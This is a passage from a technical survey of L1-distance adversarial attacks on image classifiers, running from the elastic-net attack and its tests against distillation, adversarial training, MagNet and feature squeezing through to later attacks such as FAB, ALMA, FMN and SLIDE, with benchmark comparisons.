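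Chen and colleagues also compared their attack with the iterative fast gradient method, which takes ten steps along the gradient of the training loss. On the three datasets, the EN rule's L1 distances were 47%, 53% and 87% lower than those of the method's L1 version. But the L1 version was a weak baseline, because it moves in the same direction as the L2 version and differs only in step length. A true L1 step would put the whole change on the pixel with the largest gradient, as in the linear case. On all three datasets, the L1 version's distances were larger than those of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which isn't designed to minimise L1.

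The attack also found smaller distances than the headline ones. With the L1 rule on MNIST, raising β from 0.001 to 0.05 lowered the average distance from 14.11 to 11.59, and tuning β also helped on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues computed no lower bounds, so their experiments can't show how much further the distances could fall.

The target class affects the required L1 distance more than β does. With the L1 rule, reaching the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10 took an average L1 distance of 2.60, and reaching the hardest took 8.99. Both are below the usual budget of 12, so that budget is generous against an undefended network. On MNIST, the averages ranged from 7.15 to 22.05.

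### Distillation and retraining

Defensive distillation did not stop the attack. Chen and colleagues distilled networks at temperatures from 1 to 100, where a higher temperature softens the outputs more, and the attack reached 100% success at every setting. It did have to make larger changes at temperature 100 than at 1, with the L1 rule's average distance rising from 14.0 to 18.4 on MNIST and from 5.6 to 9.8 on CIFAR-10.

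They also tried adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked versions of its training images. They took 1,000 MNIST training images and attacked each one towards all nine wrong classes, which gave 9,000 adversarial examples per attack method. They added these examples, with their correct labels, to the original training set and retrained the network.

| Examples added | L1 distance, elastic-net attack (L1 rule) | L2 distance, Carlini–Wagner attack |
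|---|---|---|
| None | 14.11 | 1.97 |
| Elastic-net | 17.04 | 2.47 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 15.49 | 2.47 |
| Both | 16.83 | 2.51 |

Both attacks still succeeded on every image. Adding the elastic-net examples raised the L1 distance by 21%, about twice the gain from the Carlini–Wagner examples, and gave the same protection against the L2 attack. Chen and colleagues conclude that L1 examples complement adversarial training. But the evidence for combining the two kinds is weak. Using both raised the Carlini–Wagner attack's L2 distance by only 2% over using one kind, and the elastic-net attack's L1 distance was slightly lower than with elastic-net examples alone. Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs. The network was also trained on a fixed set of examples that fooled an earlier network, whereas later methods generate new ones throughout training.

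### Transfer to a distilled network

The most striking result in the 2017 paper was about transfer attacks. Chen and colleagues made adversarial examples on an undefended MNIST network and tried them on a network distilled at temperature 100. The table gives the success rates at several values of the confidence parameter κ. The elastic-net columns use the EN rule.

| κ | Carlini–Wagner, random target | Elastic-net, random target | Carlini–Wagner, hardest target | Elastic-net, hardest target |
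|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5% | 8.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 44.4% | 37.0% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 30 | 78.1% | 76.3% | 23.0% | 23.7% |
| 35 | 84.2% | 87.9% | 30.5% | 47.4% |
| 40 | 87.4% | 95.2% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| 50 | 80.6% | 98.6% | 0.5% | 87.0% |
| 60 | 67.9% | 90.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

At their best settings, the elastic-net attack had a success rate of 98.6% and the Carlini–Wagner attack 87.4%. For the hardest target class, their best rates were 87% and 30.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute the elastic-net attack's higher rates to its shrinking and thresholding of small changes, which they say makes it a more robust version of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

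The pattern across κ doesn't fit this explanation well. If thresholding made perturbations more transferable in general, the elastic-net attack should also lead at moderate κ. Up to κ = 30, the two attacks were about level, and at κ = 20 the elastic-net attack was behind. The gap opened only when the Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate levelled off and then fell. Chen and colleagues attribute such falls to the optimiser failing to reach a very large margin on the source network. Much of the gap may therefore come from the difference between the optimisers, Adam with the tanh transformation and FISTA with clipping. The elastic-net attack did have one advantage at κ = 30, where its successful examples had an average L1 distance of 40, compared with 50 for Carlini–Wagner.

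### The Madry model

A later experiment helps separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the penalty. In 2017, the Madry Lab, a research group at MIT, released an adversarially trained MNIST network and invited others to attack it. The lab trained the network with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the nearest allowed point after each one. Both the training attacks and the contestants could change each pixel by at most 0.3.

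Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped this limit. They made adversarial examples from 1,000 test images against three undefended networks at once, expecting that an image that fools all three would be more likely to fool a fourth. They then tested the examples on the Madry network. The table gives the success rates for random target classes.

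| κ | Carlini–Wagner | Elastic-net, β = 0.0001 | Elastic-net, β = 0.001 | Elastic-net, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 4.8% | 27.4% |
| 30 | 69.4% | 67.5% | 75.5% | 85.8% |
| 50 | 92.9% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| 70 | 34.8% | 74.3% | 73.0% | 67.2% |

At κ = 70, the elastic-net attack with the weakest penalty was more than twice as successful as the Carlini–Wagner attack. Its L1 distances were almost as large (164 against 170), so the penalty had little effect, and a stronger penalty reduced success. The higher success therefore probably came from the optimiser. At the smaller required margin of κ = 10, changing the optimiser alone made almost no difference, but raising the penalty weight β from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased success from 1.4% to 27.4%.

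With one source network instead of three, the penalty also helped at higher κ. At κ = 50, the elastic-net attack succeeded on 36.8% of images with the weakest penalty and 67.2% with the strongest, compared with 51.5% for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

L1 attacks may work well against the network because of how it resists small changes. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so a network can ignore changes of up to 0.3 by treating every pixel as either dark or bright. With the strongest penalty at κ = 10, the largest change in a successful perturbation averaged 0.88, enough to turn a dark pixel bright.

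Untargeted attacks needed smaller changes than targeted ones. At κ = 50, the elastic-net attack succeeded on 99.6% of images with an average L1 distance of 58. PGD matched this rate only when Sharma and Chen allowed it to change every pixel by up to 0.8, which gave an L1 distance of 271.

Sharma and Chen also tried to extend the Madry defence by retraining the network against PGD with larger limits. With a limit of 0.3, the network classified 98% of unaltered images correctly, but at 0.4 and above this fell to about 11%, close to guessing. At 0.5 or more, no training method could succeed, because an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey.

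### MagNet

MagNet, a 2017 defence by D. Meng and H. Chen, leaves the classifier unchanged and screens its inputs. It uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. They are trained on normal images, so they reconstruct unusual ones poorly. MagNet rejects an image if its reconstruction differs too much from the original or if the classifier responds very differently to the two. It passes the remaining images through an autoencoder, which should remove small perturbations, and then to the classifier.

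Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, created adversarial examples against an undefended classifier and then tested them on the same classifier protected by MagNet. The attacker in this setting doesn't know that MagNet exists. They ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, at many values of κ. At the most successful settings, 90% of the elastic-net examples got past the defence on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% of the Carlini–Wagner examples.

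MagNet was weakest against adversarial examples of moderate confidence. On MNIST, its autoencoder corrected most low-confidence examples and its detectors caught most high-confidence ones, but neither worked well when the confidence parameter κ was between 10 and 20. An attacker who knows nothing about the defence couldn't pick this range on purpose, so the best attack success rates somewhat overstate what such an attacker would achieve.

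Lu and colleagues then strengthened MagNet by giving its autoencoders 256 filters per layer instead of 3. On MNIST, they also added two detectors that compare the classifier's outputs before and after reconstruction. The default CIFAR-10 version already had such detectors.

| MagNet version | Best elastic-net success, MNIST | Best elastic-net success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 90.2% | 79.8% |
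| Two more detectors | 55.6% | – |
| Larger autoencoders | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| Both changes | 66.3% | – |

The extra detectors helped. The larger autoencoders improved MagNet's defence against the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack but made it more vulnerable to the elastic-net attack, so a test using only Carlini–Wagner examples would have made them look like an improvement.

The L1 penalty again seems to matter. With the same optimiser, the EN rule's best rate on the default MNIST version rose from 46% at β = 0.001 to 90% at β = 0.1. Lu and colleagues also tested whether MagNet failed because its autoencoders were trained to minimise squared errors, which resemble the L2 distance. Autoencoders trained on absolute errors were still vulnerable.

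Lu and colleagues could not reproduce MagNet's published performance and attacked a version they had trained themselves, so the original may have been stronger. Some of their MNIST distances are also impossible, because the average L1 distances are well below the L2 distances for the same images. The success rates may be right, but readers can't learn from the paper how large the perturbations were.

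MagNet had also been defeated before. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of the defence and transferred attacks from it. Lu and colleagues showed that an attacker didn't need to know about the defence at all.

### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing looks for adversarial examples by simplifying an image and checking whether the prediction changes. One squeezer reduces the number of colour levels, and another smooths neighbouring pixels. If the classifier's output on the original differs too much from its output on any squeezed version, the detector rejects the image. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported that the method detected Carlini/Wagner attacks with 98.8% accuracy on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10.

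Sharma and Chen (2018) noted in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* that the defence's designers had tested it at κ = 10. Sharma and Chen tried larger values, attacking 100 images from each dataset. The success rates below are for untargeted attacks.

| Dataset | κ | Carlini–Wagner | Elastic-net |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 24% |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 80% |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 95% |
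| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 100% |

On MNIST, the elastic-net attack was clearly better than the Carlini–Wagner attack. At κ = 20, it evaded the detector on 80% of images with an average L1 distance of 15, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed κ = 40 and an average distance of 42 to slightly exceed that rate. Sharma and Chen write that the elastic-net attack did better "in all cases", but on CIFAR-10 the two attacks performed about equally from κ = 30. With 100 images, a difference of two percentage points is weak evidence that either attack is better.

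The iterative fast gradient method, which doesn't minimise L1, also reached 100% success in untargeted attacks on both datasets, though with much larger perturbations on MNIST. Feature squeezing thus failed mainly because its designers had tested it against weak settings of the attacks. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already defeated it by searching for images that the classifier labels the same with and without squeezing.

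### Attacks outside a defence's threat model

One objection to the attack on the Madry network is that it made larger changes than the network was trained to withstand. The Madry Lab had trained it against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and Sharma and Chen's successful examples typically contained changes of 0.8 to 1. They concede in their supplement that the network should be expected to do poorly against PGD beyond 0.3, and the same applies to the elastic-net attack. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) similarly objects to attacks on its own defence, arguing that success rates are not a useful measure of robustness if the attacker may change any pixel arbitrarily.

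There was also a positive case for L∞. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits with different labels, leaving out the 1s because many resemble 7s. A 7 and a 9 were only 19.9 apart in L1, but 0.996 apart in L∞. An L1 budget of 20 is therefore enough to turn this 7 into the 9, which changes the correct label, while an L∞ limit of 0.3 is far too small. Goodfellow adds that under L0, L1 and L2, a digit can be closer to one from another class than to a noisy copy of itself.

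Some of the attacks on the Madry network were very large by this standard. Pixel values in MNIST images average about 0.13, so erasing a typical digit takes an L1 distance of about 100. The targeted elastic-net attack at κ = 50 had an average L1 distance of 93.

Sharma and Chen reply that the limit of 0.3 is unrealistic, because a real attacker has no reason to respect it, and that L∞ alone is a poor measure of how visible a change is. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues more broadly that any single, easily defined type of perturbation is probably too narrow. Networks hardened against L∞ changes still fail on slightly rotated or shifted images, and attackers have used stickers and fake eyeglasses that no simple distance describes.

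This reply shows why an L∞ guarantee is not enough, but it applies equally to an L1 guarantee. The attack also doesn't refute the Madry Lab's claims, because the lab never claimed that its network resisted L1 changes. Sharma and Chen increased κ without setting an L1 budget, so their success rates don't measure the network's robustness at any given L1 distance. They also attacked the network only by transfer. A white-box attack might have found smaller perturbations, or gradient masking might have hindered it.

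### Whether people notice small L1 changes

Chen and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet examples as visually indistinguishable from the originals, but *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) says L1 examples are very easy to detect because abnormal pixels are scattered across the image. Neither paper tested its claim with human observers.

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports a study in which people classified altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Participants sometimes assigned two altered versions of an image to different classes even though both were equally far from the original. The study covered L0, L2 and L∞ but not L1. It also asked people what the image showed rather than whether they noticed a change, and a person can notice a change long before mistaking one object for another.

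Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured when a change to an image first becomes noticeable. They showed people photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step and stopped when the image first looked different. The researchers tested ten perturbations on each photograph, including scattered dots, solid boxes and the patterns of two L∞ attacks. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all four attention checks, and the analysis used only their answers.

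The L1 distance at which a perturbation became noticeable depended on its pattern. For the panda photograph, the median threshold was 35 for 96 scattered dots and about 4,190, or 120 times as high, for the pattern of a fast gradient attack, which covers the whole image. If people judged changes by L1 distance, the two thresholds would have been about the same.

Another comparison by Sen and colleagues shows that no p-norm, the family of distances that includes L1, L2 and L∞, matches people's judgements. They changed the red values of 288 pixels in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or grouped around the eyes. When each value changes by the same amount, the two perturbations are equally large under every p-norm. Yet participants noticed the scattered change at a median of 62 grey levels per value and the change around the eyes at 37. The location of a change affects how easily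 people notice it, and no p-norm takes location into account. Three other measures of image similarity also failed to match people's judgements.

The 3-norm came closest of the measures that Sen and colleagues tested. It is the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute changes, so it gives large changes more weight than L1 or L2 does. By this measure, reducing the L1 distance can make a perturbation more visible. The average distances on ImageNet imply a 3-norm of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 for the elastic-net attack with the L1 rule, but no more than about 0.25 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The scattered dots on the panda became noticeable at 0.8. This comparison is rough because the photographs and patterns differ, but it suggests that some of the elastic-net images would look different to an attentive viewer, although their L1 distance was less than a fifth of the Carlini–Wagner attack's.

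Participants in this study knew the original image and could return to it at any time. Someone who sees only the altered image would probably miss more.

Measures that imitate human judgement support the same conclusion. Shirian and colleagues scored ImageNet perturbations with LPIPS and DISTS, two neural-network measures of image similarity. Capping each value's change at 4/255 in one L1 attack lowered the median LPIPS score by 68% and the median DISTS score by 62%, while the attack kept 95% of its success. They present this as lower measured distortion, not as proof that people can't see the changes.

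## Later attacks that look for the smallest L1 change

The elastic-net attack repeats its whole search for each value of c, the weight on the classification loss, and can take thousands of gradient computations per image. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers proposed several attacks that avoid this repeated search. Some project the image onto an approximation of the decision boundary. One starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary towards the original. Others adjust a penalty or a distance limit as they run.

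### Projecting onto the boundary

For a linear classifier, the L1 distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the largest weight. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, apply this formula to deep networks by treating the network as linear near the current image x. For each wrong class l, their attack, FAB, estimates the L1 distance to the boundary with the correct class c as

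|Z_l(x) − Z_c(x)| / maxᵢ |∂(Z_l − Z_c)/∂xᵢ|.

FAB picks the class with the smallest estimated distance and finds the nearest valid image on the flat approximation of the boundary with that class. Under L1, it changes the most influential pixels first, as in the four-pixel example with the box.

Repeating this step would reach the real boundary but could drift far from the original image x₀. FAB therefore projects both x and x₀ onto the flat boundary and mixes the results:

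x ← clip( (1 − a)(x + ηs) + a(x₀ + ηs₀) )

Here s is the step from x to the flat boundary and s₀ is the step from x₀. The weight a is ‖s‖₁/(‖s‖₁ + ‖s₀‖₁), capped at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The weight is small when x is near the boundary, because the linear approximation is accurate only close to x. The factor η = 1.05 makes each step overshoot slightly to help the image cross the boundary. After each crossing, FAB moves the image a tenth of the way back towards x₀ and continues. At the end, it searches the line between the best image and x₀ for a closer crossing point.

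Each iteration requires two forward passes and the gradients of all the classes. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 iterations can therefore take 10,000 backward passes. For datasets with many classes, Croce and Hein provide a version that targets one class at a time.

*SparseFool* (2018) also projects onto a flat boundary but looks for perturbations that change few pixels. It first locates a nearby piece of the boundary by running DeepFool, a fast attack that stops at the first misclassified image it finds. It then makes the smallest L1 change that reaches a flat approximation of this piece without leaving the box, and repeats both steps until the class changes. Each DeepFool step needs one gradient per class, but SparseFool usually finishes after a few rounds. On ImageNet, SparseFool changed 0.21% of the pixels on average and took 7 seconds per image, according to *Robustness and invariance properties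 of image classifiers* (2022).

### Following the boundary

The Brendel–Bethge attack, from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), starts far from the original, at an image that the network already misclassifies. A binary search between the two images finds a point close to the boundary. From there, the attack moves along the boundary towards the original. At each iteration, it chooses the step s that solves

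minimise ‖x + s − x₀‖₁, with x + s a valid image on the flat approximation of the boundary and ‖s‖₂ ≤ ρ.

The limit ρ keeps the step where the approximation is reasonable. Working near the boundary avoids the flat regions around some original images, where gradients give little information. Each iteration needs only one forward and one backward pass, but it also involves solving a constrained optimisation problem, which adds to the running time.

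### Adjusting the penalty during the run

Instead of searching for the penalty separately, Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, update it together with the perturbation. Their primal-dual attack minimises

λ₁‖δ‖₁ + λ₂ log(1 + eᵐ),

where m is the margin and the two weights add up to 1. If the network still classifies the image correctly after a step, the attack raises λ₂ to push harder towards a misclassification. Once the image is misclassified, the attack lowers λ₂, and the L1 term pulls the image back. The perturbation itself follows a familiar rule: take a gradient step on the logistic loss, soft-threshold the result and clip it to the pixel range. With step size t, the threshold is tλ₁/λ₂, so it includes the step size that the published elastic-net algorithm omits. Matyasko and Chau ran 500 iterations from each starting point, with one forward and one backward pass per iteration.

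ALMA, which Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, introduced, also changes the penalty at every iteration. It minimises ‖δ‖₁ + P(m, ρ, μ), where m is now the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. This division makes m independent of the scale of the logits. The penalty function is

- P = μm + μρm² + ρ²m³/6 while the network is right (m ≥ 0)
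- P = μm/(1 − ρm) once it is wrong (m < 0)

The multiplier μ plays the role of c. At each iteration, ALMA computes the slope of P at the current m and moves μ a tenth of the way towards it. Suppose μ and ρ are both 1. At m = 0.5, the slope is 1 + 1 + 0.125 = 2.125, so μ rises to 1.11. At m = −0.5, the slope is 1/1.5² ≈ 0.44, so μ falls to 0.94. In an example that Rony and colleagues show, μ spiked during the run without this smoothing, and the final perturbations were larger. Every ten iterations, ALMA also raises ρ by 20% if it has found no adversarial example and m has barely improved.

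ALMA takes ordinary gradient steps on the whole objective, including the L1 term, and clips the result. Unlike the primal-dual attack, it has no soft-thresholding step. After finding the first adversarial example, it gradually reduces the step size to limit overshooting.

### An L1 ball that shrinks and grows

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) replaces the penalty with a limit on the L1 distance. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, describe an iteration in two parts. The first updates the radius ε of an L1 ball around the original image:

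- If the current image is misclassified, multiply ε by (1 − γ), or set it to the smallest successful distance so far if that is lower.
- If the current image is classified correctly but an earlier one was misclassified, multiply ε by (1 + γ).
- If the attack has not yet found a misclassified image, set ε to the current L1 distance plus the margin divided by the largest gradient entry.

In the second part, FMN moves the image a Euclidean distance α in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. It then projects the perturbation onto the L1 ball and clips the image to the pixel range. Both γ and α shrink during the run.

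This example follows one iteration of FMN on the four-pixel linear classifier with weights (3, −1, 0.5, 0) and an original margin of 1.2. Assume for now that every pixel can change without leaving its valid range. Suppose FMN has reached δ = (−0.4, +0.1, −0.1, 0), with ε = 0.6, γ = 0.05 and α = 0.1.

| Stage | Perturbation | L1 distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−0.400, +0.100, −0.100, 0) | 0.600 | −0.150 |
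| After the gradient step | (−0.494, +0.131, −0.116, 0) | 0.741 | −0.470 |
| After the projection | (−0.437, +0.074, −0.059, 0) | 0.570 | −0.214 |

The initial margin is negative, so the attack reduces ε to 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The gradient step takes the L1 distance to 0.741, which is 0.171 too much. To remove the excess, the projection moves each of the three changed pixels back towards its original value by 0.057. This is soft-thresholding again, but here the radius of the ball determines the threshold. The new perturbation is smaller, yet it lies further inside the wrong class because more of the change is now in the first pixel. Over later iterations, the radius shrinks until it falls below 0.4, the true minimum, and the classifier is right again. The radius then grows and shrinks around 0.4 by smaller and smaller amounts.

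The box constraint can disrupt this process. In the earlier example, the original image is (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.5), and its nearest adversarial example is at an L1 distance of 1.0. FMN starts with δ = 0 and estimates a radius of 1.2/3 = 0.4. With α = 1, one of the starting values that Pintor and colleagues used, the projection puts the whole change of 0.4 on the first pixel. Clipping then cuts the change to 0.1, because the pixel is almost black. The margin falls to 0.9, so the next radius is 0.1 + 0.9/3 = 0.4 again, and the attack produces the same image. It makes no progress until α drops below about 0.48, just over halfway through the run.

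The stall happens because the pixels share one L1 budget, and clipping the first pixel leaves 0.3 of it unused. The elastic-net and primal-dual attacks can clip after soft-thresholding without this problem because they penalise each pixel separately. FAB's projection accounts for the box and would find the perturbation (−0.1, +0.9, 0, 0) immediately. Real images have thousands of pixels, so a complete stall is less likely, but clipping can still waste part of the radius. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes a version of FMN that starts with an unlimited radius, so it can explore before any constraint applies. In the example, this version crosses the boundary on its third step.

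### Distances compared with the elastic-net attack

Matyasko and Chau compared most of these attacks on the same networks, using 1,000 test images from each dataset. They ran the elastic-net attack with the L1 decision rule, β = 0.05 and nine search steps of 10,000 iterations each. The table shows the average L1 distances of successful untargeted attacks. The L∞-trained and L2-trained networks had adversarial training against L∞ and L2 attacks, respectively.

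| Network | SparseFool | Elastic-net | Brendel–Bethge | FAB, 100 starts | Primal-dual, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 8.71 | 6.21 | 6.59 | 6.04 | 5.87 |
| MNIST, L∞-trained | 207.70 | 6.73 | 6.32 | 3.48 | 2.32 |
| MNIST, L2-trained | 16.52 | 11.96 | 13.97 | 12.15 | 10.93 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.99 | 2.90 | 2.83 | 2.86 | 2.58 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 10.74 | 5.63 | 6.53 | 6.07 | 5.09 |
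| CIFAR-10, L2-trained | 13.77 | 7.79 | 8.78 | 8.02 | 7.16 |

On five of the six networks, the primal-dual attack found distances only 5% to 11% smaller than the elastic-net attack did. Several different algorithms therefore found similar distances on these networks, although they could all have missed the same closer examples. With 100 starts, the primal-dual attack took about 3.2 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.5 hours for the elastic-net attack. With ten starts, it took 22 minutes and still found smaller distances than the elastic-net attack on all six networks. SparseFool took 13 minutes, but its distances were the largest on every network.

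The exception is the L∞-trained MNIST network, the Madry model from the previous section, where the primal-dual attack cut the average distance by 66%. Croce and Hein found a similar weakness in the same model. At an L1 budget of 5, its robust accuracy was 76% against the elastic-net attack but 18% against FAB with 100 starts. With a single start, FAB only reduced it to 78%. Croce and Hein attribute such differences to gradient masking, which affects FAB less because FAB uses only the gradient's direction, not its size.

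The primal-dual attack's average L1 change of 2.32 on this model is also far below the 58 of Sharma and Chen's untargeted transfer examples, which were designed to be misclassified with high confidence. By this measure, the model is easier to fool than the undefended network, whose average is 5.87.

The primal-dual attack's advantage was less clear on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. Averaged over three networks and five L1 budgets, robust accuracy was 36.1% against the elastic-net attack. Against the primal-dual attack, it was 38.2% with one start and 35.2% with ten.

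Rony and colleagues compared ALMA and FMN with the elastic-net attack and counted each attack's passes through the network. The next table gives the median L1 distance, with the attack success rate in brackets. Each value is a geometric mean over three or four networks, most of them adversarially trained.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Forward and backward passes, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
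| Elastic-net, 9 × 1,000 iterations | 19.19 (97.8%) | 5.44 (100%) | 12.83 (100%) | 6,430 |
| FAB, 1,000 iterations | 24.21 (99.8%) | 3.78 (99.0%) | 8.88 (89.1%) | 12,001 |
| FMN, 1,000 iterations | 7.34 (95.4%) | 3.54 (99.8%) | 7.58 (93.9%) | 2,000 |
| ALMA, 1,000 iterations | 7.16 (100%) | 3.69 (100%) | 12.10 (100%) | 2,000 |

FMN found the smallest distances on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but failed on some images, while ALMA succeeded on all of them. On ImageNet, ALMA's median distance was only 6% below the elastic-net attack's. FMN was also fast. With 100 iterations on CIFAR-10, it reached a median of 3.64, a third below the elastic-net attack's, using about 3% as many passes.

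ALMA minimises its L1 term with an ordinary gradient method and beat the elastic-net attack by 32% on CIFAR-10. This suggests that the tanh version of the elastic-net attack did poorly because its L1 penalty was too weak, although ALMA also differs from that version in other ways.

Pintor and colleagues did not test the elastic-net attack, but their results show how much tuning can matter. On the Madry model, FAB's median L1 distance was 3.08 when they chose the best of several runs for each image, and 225.7 when they used the same settings for all images. FMN's median rose only from 2.95 to 4.18. The 225.7 is hard to reconcile with Croce and Hein's test, in which a single FAB run fooled the model on about half the images at an L1 distance of 10. Pintor and colleagues used a different implementation of FAB, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

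### Searching without gradients

Black-box attacks can also minimise L1, but they have to query the model instead of using its gradients. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted class and a misclassified image to start from. It tries random steps towards the original image and keeps those that preserve the misclassification. The Brendel–Bethge attack also moves from a misclassified image towards the original, but it chooses its steps using gradients.

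The Pointwise attack suits sparse distances better. It also starts from a misclassified image, often the original with salt-and-pepper noise. It resets one value at a time to its original level, keeping each reset that leaves the image misclassified, and makes repeated passes until it can reset no more values. A binary search can then move each value that still differs as close to the original as possible. Every reset lowers the L1 distance, but the result can depend on the order in which the attack tries the values, and one pass over a fully altered CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 queries.

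Zeroth-order ADMM uses scores instead of predicted classes. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) splits a problem into parts and gives each part its own copy of the perturbation. One copy handles the L1 distance and the box constraint, where soft-thresholding and clipping give an exact solution without queries. The other handles the classification loss, whose gradient the attack estimates by making small random changes to the image and measuring the effect on the scores. A third variable penalises differences between the copies and gradually brings them together. The gradient estimates are noisy, so the attack generally needs many more queries than a white-box attack needs gradients.

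### Rankings under equal budgets

Researchers who proposed a new attack usually chose the settings for the attacks they compared it with. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks under a common limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For L1, they ran 21 implementations on five CIFAR-10 networks and 10 implementations on four ImageNet networks. The team included the lead researchers behind FMN and ALMA, but neither attack ranked first for L1.

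Their score, called optimality, compares each attack with the best result that any tested attack found for each image. For every attack, they plot robust accuracy against the budget and measure the area A under the curve. With A* for the combined best results, and B for the area if robust accuracy never fell below its starting value, the score is

optimality = (B − A) / (B − A*).

An attack scores 100% if it matches the best result on every image. The score only compares attacks with each other, so even a perfect score doesn't measure how far the results are from the true minimum.

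| Attack | Optimality, CIFAR-10 | Optimality, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual | 93.2% | 97.3% |
| L1-APGD | 90.9% | 98.0% |
| Elastic-net | about 70% | 90.7% |

L1-APGD is a fixed-budget attack from *Mind the Box*. To find its smallest successful budget, Cinà and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per image, first doubling or halving the budget, then using binary search. On ImageNet, it was about three times slower than the primal-dual attack, and their results differed by 0.7 percentage points.

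The elastic-net attack came fifth on both datasets, though on ImageNet it used only about 600 of the 2,000 passes allowed. Its score may also understate what it can do, because Cinà and colleagues kept each library's default settings, apart from shortening the Carlini–Wagner attack to fit the limit. The best elastic-net implementation, Foolbox's, defaults to 10,000 iterations per search step, which can use up the limit before the search for c has made much progress.

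Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results. On CIFAR-10, the original L1-APGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the toolbox's default of restarting the attack five times at each budget instead of once, which uses up the available passes before the attack tries smaller budgets. The toolbox's elastic-net attack scored 53.3% and succeeded on only 85% of images, compared with 100% for Foolbox's version.

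Foolbox's Brendel–Bethge attack succeeded on 38% of CIFAR-10 images, even with no limit on the distance. The attack starts from a misclassified image, so it should almost never fail when the distance is unlimited. The low rate suggests a problem with the code or its starting points. The original implementation crashes if any image in a batch lacks a misclassified starting point. Rony and colleagues had left the attack out of their comparison because its official implementations kept crashing.

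## Attacks that work within a fixed L1 budget

A fixed-budget attack can use every iteration to try to make the classifier fail within the L1 limit ε, because it doesn't have to find the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Researchers use these attacks for measuring robust accuracy at a given budget and for adversarial training, where the attack must be fast because it runs on every batch of images.

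Attacks under L2 and L∞ usually use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a gradient step and then returns to the nearest allowed point. Both parts cause problems under L1, because the natural gradient step changes only one pixel value and the obvious way of returning to the allowed set leaves part of the budget unused.

### One pixel value per step

PGD moves in the direction that raises the loss most per unit of distance. Under L1, this means changing only the pixel value with the largest gradient entry, as with the linear classifier. But a deep network's gradient is reliable only near the current image, and no value can change by more than 1. An attack that changes one value per step therefore needs at least 12 steps to use up a budget of 12. After 100 steps, it has changed at most 100 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

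Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed the sparse L1 descent attack (SLIDE), which changes a fixed share of the values at each step. One iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Ignore any pixel value that is already at 0 or 1 if the step would push it out of range.
3. Select the values with the largest gradient entries, for example the top 1%.
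4. Move all the selected values by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the loss, so that the changes add up to the step size.
5. Project the perturbation onto the L1 ball and clip the image to the pixel range.

On CIFAR-10, the top 1% is 31 values. Croce and Hein used a step size of 3.06 at a budget of 12, so each selected value moves by about 0.1, or 25 grey levels.

In tests of up to 1,000 steps on undefended networks, SLIDE with a well-chosen share raised the loss far more than single-value PGD did. It roughly matched the slower elastic-net attack. At a budget of 7.8, Tramèr and Boneh measured a robust accuracy of 66.6% against either attack on a CIFAR-10 network trained with L1 attacks. On one trained with L∞ attacks, they measured 19.4% against SLIDE and 17.6% against the elastic-net attack.

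### Averaging instead of projecting
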